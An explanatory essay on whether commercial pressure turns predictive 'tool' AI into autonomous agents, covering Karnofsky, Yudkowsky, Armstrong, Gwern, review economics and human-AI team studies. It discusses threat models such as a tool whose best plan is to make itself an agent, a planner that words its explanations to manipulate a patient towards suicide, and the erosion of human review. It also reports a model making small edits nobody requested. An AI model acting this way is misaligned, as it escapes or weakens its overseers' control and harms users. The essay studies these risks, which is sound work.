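# Commercial pressure to turn predictive AI products into autonomous agents

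## What separates a predictor, a tool and an agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) products differ in how much they leave to the people who use them. Some only provide information, such as a credit score, a weather forecast, or a chatbot's answer or draft letter, and a person decides whether and how to use it. Others act themselves, for example by sending the letter, moving money, editing a program or steering a car. Many writers on AI risk regard the products that only inform as safer, because a person can refuse to act on the output. Since 2012 they have also debated whether such products can last, or whether buyers and competition will favour systems that act by themselves. These writers use words like "tool" and "agent" loosely, but a single journey can illustrate the differences.

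### One journey to the airport

A traveller has to reach an airport by nine. An app that forecasts a forty-minute drive is a prediction-only product because it provides only information, which the traveller may use or ignore. A route planner that compares routes and displays the best one is tool AI, a system that works out which action would be best and reports it to a person instead of carrying it out. The two terms overlap because "tool AI" describes what the software computes, while "prediction-only" describes what the customer receives. A company that sells only the route planner therefore still sells a prediction-only product, since all the traveller gets is a line on a map.

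If the planner also books a taxi, it changes something beyond the screen, because a driver sets off and the traveller owes a fare. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, checking the result of each before choosing the next. A planner that makes one booking and stops barely qualifies, but one that responds to a cancellation by trying another firm and finally buying a train ticket is an agent. A self-driving car is clearly an agent, because it turns the wheel, measures where it has gone and turns the wheel again, many times a second.

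The term "oracle" comes from the discussion of machines far more intelligent than people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. From outside, an oracle looks just like the route planner. But unlike the route planner's builders, an oracle's builders close every channel except the one for answers, because they fear that the system has goals of its own and would pursue them given the chance.

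### Two instruction sets

The usual contrast between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to give future AI goals compatible with human ones. One of his objections was that it assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

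Holden Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent's second step is to "Execute Action A." The tool's is to summarise the calculation for a person, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well.

The idea was a year old by then. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had argued it out by email, and Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute. Adapted to the traveller, it runs roughly like this:

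```
for each route in possible_routes:
    outcome = predict(route, traffic_data)
    score   = value(outcome, traveller_wishes)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_route = route
report(best_route)
```

Put `drive` in place of `report` in the last line and the tool becomes an agent in Karnofsky's sense. (A real car would have to run the whole program again every fraction of a second, since traffic does not hold still.)

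Karnofsky then argued that the tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, software that outdoes people in every relevant way. He wrote that practically all software so far could run as a tool, and that even Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could list its top answers with their scores. His other reason was an intuition, held without great confidence, that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them, both of which come before any execution. If programmers can separate those steps from execution, they can leave execution out.

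Karnofsky thought a tool safer because of the missing step. It isn't trying to maximise any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to mislead its user. Its mistakes appear on a screen first, where people can catch them and correct the program. An all-powerful agent would provide no such feedback. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome from an AGI agent above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best experts had checked the proof that it was Friendly. But in the emails with Tallinn he also called a tool of this power "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. On his account, a tool removes the danger of a machine pursuing its own goal but not the danger from its owner.

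### The institute's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in a reply the same year that an agent and a planner would resemble each other far more on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model of the world, a way to locate the human user within that model, and some criterion for a good outcome, so both need the same rare specialists to get these right.

He then objected to the last line of the program, which looks harmless. No planner for broad problems can check every possible action, as the loop above is written to do. Even for the Rubik's Cube, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 passed before anyone had a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A general planner must therefore search by shortcuts, and the plan it finds depends partly on those shortcuts. Someone must then explain the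 plan. For the chess computer Deep Blue, the only available justification for a move was a search tree with billions of branches. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, the recommendation rests on a claim about protein folding that no unaided person can check.

Designers might respond by having the program seek explanations that its reader will understand and that will prove accurate. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show what could follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is near and unavoidable, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease at no cost. The example applies only to a program that chooses its wording for the effect on the reader. A route planner doesn't do this, but a chatbot trained on users'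 approval comes closer.

Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012), concluding that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". He granted tools one advantage. People would stop carrying out a tool's plan if they recognised it as monstrous halfway through, whereas an agent could continue. But he argued that this favours plans that people will not want to stop until it is too late, and he judged a superintelligent tool only slightly safer than a free agent. Both critics had in mind a machine that entirely outclasses its users, and their objections weaken as the machine gets closer to a route planner.

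Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on superintelligence. He thought Karnofsky's picture of software as a partner that makes suggestions came from a biased sample, because people notice the programs that talk to them. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without prompting the user, factory robots move without a worker to steer them, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In most cases, he wrote, "human advice is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". This claim about costs can be tested in the market for ordinary products.

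The rest of the reply defended the institute for passing over tools. It argued that AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen them as the obvious answer either, so the omission was hardly negligent, and that comparing the safety of designs was work for full-time specialists.

In the comments, Karnofsky conceded that computers may model the world in ways people cannot read, but replied that good interfaces had repeatedly dealt with this in normal software. Yudkowsky pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and anyone would struggle to explain its predictions. Karnofsky later moved a good way towards his critics on this point. His 2016 piece for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives two technical reasons. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, makes it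 extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, may make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

### From text predictor to agent

The AI that then came to dominate fits neither man's sketch very well. A large language model is, at bottom, a text predictor: developers train it to continue whatever text it receives, and further training shapes the continuations into useful answers. It does not loop over every possible action, and it executes nothing. Text goes in, text comes out. What turns it into an agent is a scaffold, ordinary software around the model that passes its outputs to other programs and returns the results to it:

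```
prompt = instructions + user_request
repeat:
    text = model(prompt)
    if text contains no tool request:
        show text to the user and stop
    result = run(tool request in text)
    prompt = prompt + text + result
```

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's commercial programming agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool request. A single instruction from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the main output is often the code the agent has written or changed on the user's machine, rather than the closing message.

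The traveller's request would go through the same steps. On the first pass, the model's text contains a request for traffic news, and the scaffold looks it up and adds "motorway closed" to the prompt. The model continues that longer prompt with a request for train times, and on the next pass it orders a ticket. No programmer wrote a rule to switch to a train when the motorway is closed. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes agents, in which the large language model (LLM) directs its own steps, from what it calls workflows, in which programmers set the steps in advance. By that test, the planner with one hard-wired taxi booking is a workflow. The guide adds that agents are "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

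Tallinn anticipated something like this in the 2011 emails, when he asked whether it would be rather trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into an acting system by adding a main loop around the predictor. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely". Karnofsky's case for tools relied on execution being a separate step that programmers could leave out. But programmers or their customers can also add that step, and with a language model this takes little work.

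### Degrees of autonomy

So far the agent has looked like something a system either is or is not. In products it is more a question of how much happens between one human decision and the next, which is what autonomy means here. A short scale covers most cases:

| Degree | What the software does | On the way to the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Reports an option for a person to carry out | Shows the fastest route and a taxi firm's number |
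| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits for a yes | Fills in the booking and sends it once the traveller confirms |
| Acts and reports afterwards | Carries out the action, then informs the person | Books the taxi, finds another if it fails to come, and sends the receipt |

The upper two rows have a human in the loop, a person who must approve or perform an action before it takes effect. The self-driving car belongs in the bottom row because, once someone chooses the destination, it may drive for forty minutes without another human decision.

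The same product can occupy several rows. For example, it might look up train times freely but wait for approval before it pays. Bolin explains that the prompt in Codex describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission to run a command. If the user changes the approval mode during a task, the scaffold adds a message with the new rules to the prompt. The sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, covers only the command tool that Codex supplies; tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic also describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet an obstacle, or stop after a maximum number of passes through the loop.

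In 2012, Karnofsky allowed for movement along such a scale. He wrote that a tool might propose which data to collect, and that its operators could drop human review of particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. He offered this as a cautious procedure, but it also describes how a tool can become an agent without anyone deciding to build one.

The protection an approval gives is harder to judge than the table suggests. Someone confirming a taxi booking understands what they are approving, but someone asked to approve two hundred commands in an afternoon may not read them all. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply that he had thought a lot about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

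Each step down the table reduces the buyer's waiting time and removes a chance to refuse. In 2011, Tallinn told Karnofsky that groups with rival systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time their machines spent idle, for example while waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a system to win outright. The pressure is more relevant in a market where many firms sell to many customers year after year, because waiting for a person puts a product at a disadvantage every day. The essayist Gwern Branwen later developed this argument in economic terms. It is unclear whether firms will keep selling tools under this pressure, even if tools are safer.

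## Why would a system that acts earn more than one that advises?

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, argues that agents earn more than tools and also become more intelligent. The argument for the first claim, the only one about markets, can be summarized as four premises. First, buyers want an outcome, and advice is only a step towards it. Second, the person who turns advice into action takes time and has to be paid. Third, that person's corrections lose value as the system improves. Fourth, where firms compete, one of them will eventually remove the person, and the others will then have to follow or lose business.

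### Outcomes instead of advice

Gwern points out that people want to find a particular photo, not to get a low error score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Investors want profit, and a person can't act fast enough to use a tip about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Drivers want to reach their destination without having to drive. A prediction-only product gives customers a substitute for what they want and leaves them to do the rest, so a company can charge more for a product that also does the rest.

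This argument applies better to errands than to questions. Someone who asks a chatbot what a diagnosis means, or why a mortgage application failed, wants to understand something, and an agent has no further step to take over.

YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. It then switched to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that accounts for what each recommendation leads to later. In a 2019 talk that Gwern cites, the lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The gain came from optimizing for the outcome the company wanted, which may not have been the one its users wanted. Saved wages can't explain the gain, because nobody had been approving the old recommendations one by one.

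Gwern uses the armed forces to illustrate the effect of rivalry. The US Air Force had trouble hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that operational pressure was leading those pilots to give approval without real scrutiny. American officials had insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

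He also concedes that unusual situations, regulation and the fear of rare but very bad outcomes (tail risks) may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The worry that one failure will hit every copy of a system at once, as when someone hacks a whole fleet of drones, may have the same effect. "But the pressure will always be there", he adds. He forecasts that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

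### The slowest step

The cost in time follows from Amdahl's law, a piece of arithmetic that computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will help. Suppose human review takes a share s of the whole cycle, and everything else becomes k times faster. Then:

```
speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 - s) / k)
```

The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however large k becomes. If a job takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 minutes of review, review is a sixth of the total, so even an infinitely fast AI can make the job at most six times faster.

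| AI work | Review | Whole job | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | none | 1.2 times |
| 25 min | 10 min | 35 min | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 4 times | 3 times |
| 1 min | 10 min | 11 min | 5.5 times | 11 times |

The reviewer in this table never gets any slower. At the start, dropping the review hardly seems worth an argument, but once the AI needs only a minute, the review is nearly the whole job. (Gwern makes a small slip here. He writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%, when the figure is 11%, because 1 divided by 0.9 is 1.11.)

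Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed. In practice, the person's share of the delay would be far larger. If a program decides in 50 microseconds and a very alert person needs one second, removing the person makes decisions about 20,000 times faster. But the firm then has nobody who can stop a mistake. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern was not very surprised. He argues that no firm in that business can stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions, so when a program goes wrong, people struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

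Most work is delayed less than the law implies, because the law describes one job waiting for one person. An office can let the software start the next job while the last one waits for approval. One reviewer who needs 10 minutes per job can then keep up with five agents that take 50 minutes each. But if the agents come to need only a minute per job, a single agent keeps ten reviewers busy, and the office has to pay them all to avoid a delay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 guide to running programming agents, similarly notes that review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more changes to a program.

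In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model on this mismatch. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They think this explains which AI products took off first. People can check a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, so checking costs almost nothing compared with the value of the output, which is not true of longer jobs.

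The paper calls the human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable", and speed is only part of the reason. Firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would have become expert reviewers, while existing experts turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. These are theoretical predictions from a model, but they suggest that the third premise could be partly self-fulfilling, since reviewers who get less practice will also catch fewer mistakes.

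### When a check pays for itself

Whether a firm should keep a reviewer depends on what the reviewer saves. A simple rule compares the two sides. Let p be the share of the system's actions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. Review pays when:

```
p × d × L > c
```

Suppose an agent orders spare parts for a factory. A wrong part costs $200 to send back, a reviewer catches 70% of wrong orders, and each check costs $10. If the agent gets 10% of orders wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.7 × $200 = $14 on average, so the reviewer is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 5%, a check saves only $7, and the firm loses $3 on each one. But if a wrong part stops the production line and costs $20,000, a check saves $1,400 at the higher error rate and $700 at the lower one,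 so the reviewer is worth keeping at both.

The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), or about 7% for the $200 part and 0.07%, one order in 1,400, for the $20,000 part. If the agent starts with a 10% error rate, its makers have to halve that rate once before a reviewer costs more than they save on the cheaper part, and about seven times on the more expensive one. Gwern is right that corrections lose value as a system improves, but how long that takes depends mostly on what a mistake costs. In this formula, his tail risks are very large values of L.

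The value of d can also fall sharply if the reviewer stops reading carefully. If the reviewer catches only one wrong order in ten, each check on the $200 part saves $2 at the higher error rate and still costs $10. Gwern expects people to check less the more they use and trust a system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on the same problem, in which people checked AI output more carefully when checking took less effort or when they could see that an error would be serious.

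The simple rule leaves out the good work that reviewers wrongly reject. At a 10% error rate, 90% of orders are right. If the reviewer blocks 3% of those, at a cost of $200 each, the firm loses an average of $5.40 per order. That reduces the saving from $14 to $8.60, which is less than the check costs.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives nearly the same formula from the worker's side. Its "verification surplus" is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of catching the error, times the value of correcting it, minus the cost of checking. In the model, workers choose how much effort to put into checking, and a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from careful checking to none. A firm's review process might therefore fail quite suddenly, even if no one has become lazier.

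Workers in the model also weigh only their own losses. Suppose the person who approves the parts orders feels just half of the $200 loss. A check is then worth $7 to that person and $14 to the firm, so the employee has reason to stop checking while the firm still wants the checks. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that firms will find it "privately rational" to deploy unverified agents, because they keep the gains and other people carry part of the risk. In practice, L is the loss to whoever makes the decision, so a market can remove reviewers whom the public would have paid to keep.

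So far each error has stood alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the case in which unreviewed mistakes feed into later unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything when the expected harm of an action exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise nothing. If they do spread, something in between can be best. Write h for the expected harm of a single unreviewed action and β for how strongly errors spread. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then:

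```
a = (c - h) / (2 × β × h)
```

With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions unreviewed. With harm at 80% of the review cost, the share drops to 8%, so people should check almost everything even though the harm from a single mistake is still less than the review cost. This partly addresses Gwern's point about correlated failures. It also makes the choice less stark than his, since a firm can keep a person on some of the steps.

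### Prediction and judgement

Applying the rule requires knowing how bad an error would be. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat finding this out as a separate task, which they call judgement. Prediction uses available data to estimate the state of the world, θ. Judgement works out the payoff, u(x, θ), of each possible action x in each state.

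Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was honest or fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is unsure, it has to weigh the harm of turning away an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief. If the first costs $15 in lost goodwill and the second costs $200, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 7% chance of fraud. Someone has to judge those costs once, and a program can then apply that judgement to millions of payments without asking anybody.

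In radiology, the right action is harder to decide in advance. Software might report a 66.6% chance that a liver mass is benign and a 33.3% chance that it is malignant. Whether to operate still depends on what each outcome would mean for the patient, and the answer may differ between a healthy forty-year-old and a frail ninety-year-old.

Agrawal and colleagues think a predictor becomes an automatic system when someone can specify the judgement beforehand. In their view, self-driving cars became possible because it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation, once the car can tell which situation it is in. They speculate that machines could handle common situations, where someone has already worked out the best action, and the rarest ones, where nobody can predict enough to improve on a safe default. People would be most useful in between, where a reliable prediction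 exists but the situation comes up too seldom for anyone to have written a rule.

Better prediction moves more situations into that middle band, so at first it can raise the demand for human judgement. Firms can then study those judgements and program them, which shrinks the band from the other side. Either effect could be larger in the model. This qualifies Gwern's third premise, because a person's contribution may become more valuable for a while before it becomes less so.

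The chapter dates from a 2017 conference and assumes that only people can exercise judgement. Language models have weakened that assumption. The traveller's agent switched to a train even though it had no rule for closed motorways. Catalini and colleagues argue more generally that agents increasingly take over the judgement that models like the chapter's reserve for humans. The three economists have since become more guarded. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) treat AI tools as replacements for skill in carrying out a task, and say that whether the tools complement judgement depends on the type of tool.

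### Do people still add anything?

Gwern uses advanced chess, in which players may consult a computer during the game, as a complete history of how the human player's value declined. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Around 2000, players who weren't grandmasters let the program do most of the playing, but they still won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, even slips of the mouse, that a program could exploit. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

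By that account, people could still improve chess programs' play for about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so a machine can outplay every human and still benefit from a human's help. Gwern's other example is weaker. He notes that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts whether pilots make flying safer overall, but accident figures leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

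*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test so far. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

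People working with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. A firm that cared only about the measured performance would have done better, on average, to use only the better of the two.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, while the AI scored 73% and the pair 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, while the AI again scored 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI. If that is right, reviewers start to lower performance at about the point where the system overtakes them, which is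 sooner than in chess.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work often combines an idea with much routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are better at.

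Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the first set. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Because peer review takes time, many of the models studied must also have been well behind those on sale in late 2026. With stronger models, there would be more tasks where adding a person makes the result worse than the AI's alone.

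In the new data, combinations of people and AI came out ahead more often when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the same decision. This is only a correlation. If it holds, it is good news for workers but less so for companies selling prediction-only products, because a person who hands over a whole subtask and doesn't redo it has already given the software more autonomy.

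Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had participants complete 30 trials in one session and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the pair tended to outperform the better of the two working alone, by 0.30; with explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. In the three studies with trial-by-trial data, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. That helps the pair catch up with the AI, but a buyer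 could get the same answers by using the AI alone.

How people and software exchange information also seems to matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. People improved even with a small model that scored only 39%, and even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, 1,621 people saw a fixed recommendation with an explanation and could not reply, and the pairs did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. An approval screen looks more like the second set-up, since it shows a finished proposal that the user can only accept or reject.

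Some of the more direct comparisons since then come from medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. A later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, used a system designed for joint work. Doctor and AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and differed. Accuracy rose from 75% to 85% when the AI went first and to 82% when the doctor did. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either. A 2026 study of simulated consultations, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also found no significant difference between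 assisted physicians and the AI alone. Such results give a buyer no cost reason to keep the doctor, who adds a salary but no clear gain in accuracy over the AI alone.

In contrast, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that, in more than 2,000 written cases, pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those from individual physicians, single models, groups of physicians, or groups of models. Physicians and models make different mistakes, so each can correct the other. But pooling requires a full diagnosis from the physicians, which costs far more than having them glance at the AI's answer. By the break-even rule, pooling makes sense where errors are expensive.

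These studies support the third premise for decisions in which the AI already outperforms the person reviewing its finished answer. They provide little evidence about cases where L is very large. Average accuracy counts every error equally, so a reviewer who lowers it could still be worth paying for if they stop one mistaken $20,000 order. Most of the experiments also concern advice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for hours, and researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

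### Agents against people with tools

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who credits Gwern's essay with inspiring his views on agency, makes a stronger claim. He argues that once human-level agents can be built, they will be able to outcompete people equipped with the best tools of the day in every important competition, whether for money, power or knowledge. He thinks futures in which tools make such agents unnecessary are incoherent, or at least very implausible.

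Others have been less certain. Kokotajlo notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put a 20% chance on agents not being powerful enough, compared with other systems, to give people a reason to build them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win on economic grounds despite the benefits of agency. The word "every" is the weakest part of Kokotajlo's claim. In the experiments, people made a stronger AI's results worse on average, but pooled diagnoses are a clear exception, and where errors do enough harm, it can make sense to keep a human reviewer even if the agent is right more often. His claim also covers only agents that have reached human level. A less capable agent can still replace a person if mistakes do little harm and waiting does a lot, as in the trading example.

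Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument from Gwern's similarly titled essay. Armstrong imagines a tool that searches for the best plan to reach a goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner could use. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A less direct plan could make the tool into an agent as a side effect, or ensure that people always follow the tool's advice.

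Readers objected that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would have no use for an agent that keeps going. The reply in the comments was that even if a tool suggests a plan and then stops as instructed, the plan itself can turn the tool into an agent. The discussion left open how far this toy example applies to real systems.

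Armstrong's argument would apply even without a market, to a machine with one owner and no competitors, provided that the machine could recognise itself as something to be used in a plan. Gwern's argument applies even to a route planner that models only roads, because customers and firms turn it into an agent. One reader of Armstrong's post raised a point closer to Gwern's, asking how anyone could keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

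## Does being able to act also make a system's answers better?

Gwern's economic argument leaves companies that sell only answers fairly safe, since their customers have no task for an agent to take over. But Gwern also argues that agents will threaten these companies by giving better answers, because the methods that let a system choose actions in the world also let it choose what to look at, how long to keep computing and which data to ask for. A passive system makes its best guess from whatever it receives.

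Many of his examples come from statistics and predate modern AI. Researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. When people compare two queues and join the better one, the longest expected wait is much shorter than when they pick a queue at random. Looking at a third queue adds little further benefit.

Neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI, make similar choices internally. Attention mechanisms let a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the few words in a long sentence that determine how to translate the next word. With adaptive computation, a network also takes more steps on hard questions than on easy ones. Its designers have to penalise each extra step, since a network that minimised only its errors would take as many steps as it could on every question.

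### Ten tests instead of two thousand

The clearest gain comes from active learning, in which a system chooses which data to request. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a glue fails. Each test uses up one sample and shows only whether the glue held.

A passive learner gets test results at random temperatures. The failure point lies between the hottest sample that held and the coolest that failed, and after n tests that gap is about 2/n of the whole range. Narrowing the gap to a tenth of a degree, a thousandth of the range, takes about 2,000 tests.

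An active learner tests at 50 degrees first. If the glue holds, the failure point is above 50, so the next test is at 75. If it fails there, the next is at 62.5. Every test halves the remaining range:

```
remaining range after n tests = 100 / 2^n degrees
```

| Precision wanted | Random tests (about) | Chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 20 | 4 |
| 1 degree | 200 | 7 |
| 0.1 degrees | 2,000 | 10 |
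| 0.01 degrees | 20,000 | 14 |

For an error of ε, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε), a result Gwern takes from a 2010 survey by Settles. The saving comes from seeing each result before choosing the next test, because most temperatures are far from the failure point and testing them reveals almost nothing. Careful planning in advance doesn't achieve the same saving, since a technician who spaces the tests evenly still needs 999 of them to find the failure point to within a tenth of a degree.

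Real measurements are sometimes wrong, and a single error permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If one test in ten gives a wrong reading, all ten readings are right only 35% of the time. Testing five samples at each temperature and going with the majority raises the chance of success to about 92%. That takes 50 tests, still far fewer than 2,000.

Choice also helps where existing records have gaps. Gwern gives the example of the board game Go, where some strategies are so bad that no competent player tries them. These strategies never appear in records of human games, so a program that has learned only from those records may respond to them badly. More games of the same kind won't help much, because the program needs examples of positions that good players avoid.

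Software can gain this information without running the laboratory itself, at least when it needs only a few tests. A program could suggest 50 degrees, wait for a technician to do the test, and then suggest 75. The technician would still do ten tests instead of 2,000, although the program would spend most of its time waiting. But when a problem takes a million small trials, such as working out how a robot arm should grip an object, nobody can approve each one.

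### The superset proof

Gwern also offers a general argument, which he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to act and only communicate, which makes it a tool. The set of possible agents, A, therefore includes every possible tool, T, and the best member of a larger set can't be worse than the best member of a smaller one:

```
if T is contained in A, then
best score in A ≥ best score in T
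```

The proof is correct, but it compares the best systems that could exist, while a company sells the best system it can build on its budget. Unlike a tool, an agent must also learn when to search, what to search for and when to stop, which takes data and computing power that could have been used for learning to answer. Gwern concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build, may need more data and can take far more computing power to train, but he expects their advantage to grow anyway as chips and datasets improve. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about engineering, and the proof does not support it.

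Gwern also makes the proof conditional on the agent having enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help. Current models don't always meet this condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks taken from real projects. The model solved more tasks correctly when it was allowed to work longer on each one, but its overall score peaked at the medium setting and then fell, because with more time it occasionally made small changes that nobody had requested, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. The grading is strict and fails any change outside the task, even a helpful one. An instruction to be brief reduced the extra edits.

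Another problem is that the essay counts internal choices as actions. A network makes choices about attention and adaptive computation while calculating its answer, so in Karnofsky's two instruction sets they belong to the first step, which tools and agents share. Choosing which stored examples to learn from also belongs to that step. A route planner that examines the motorways before the side streets is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore shows that good tools contain many internal choices, which Karnofsky had no reason to deny.

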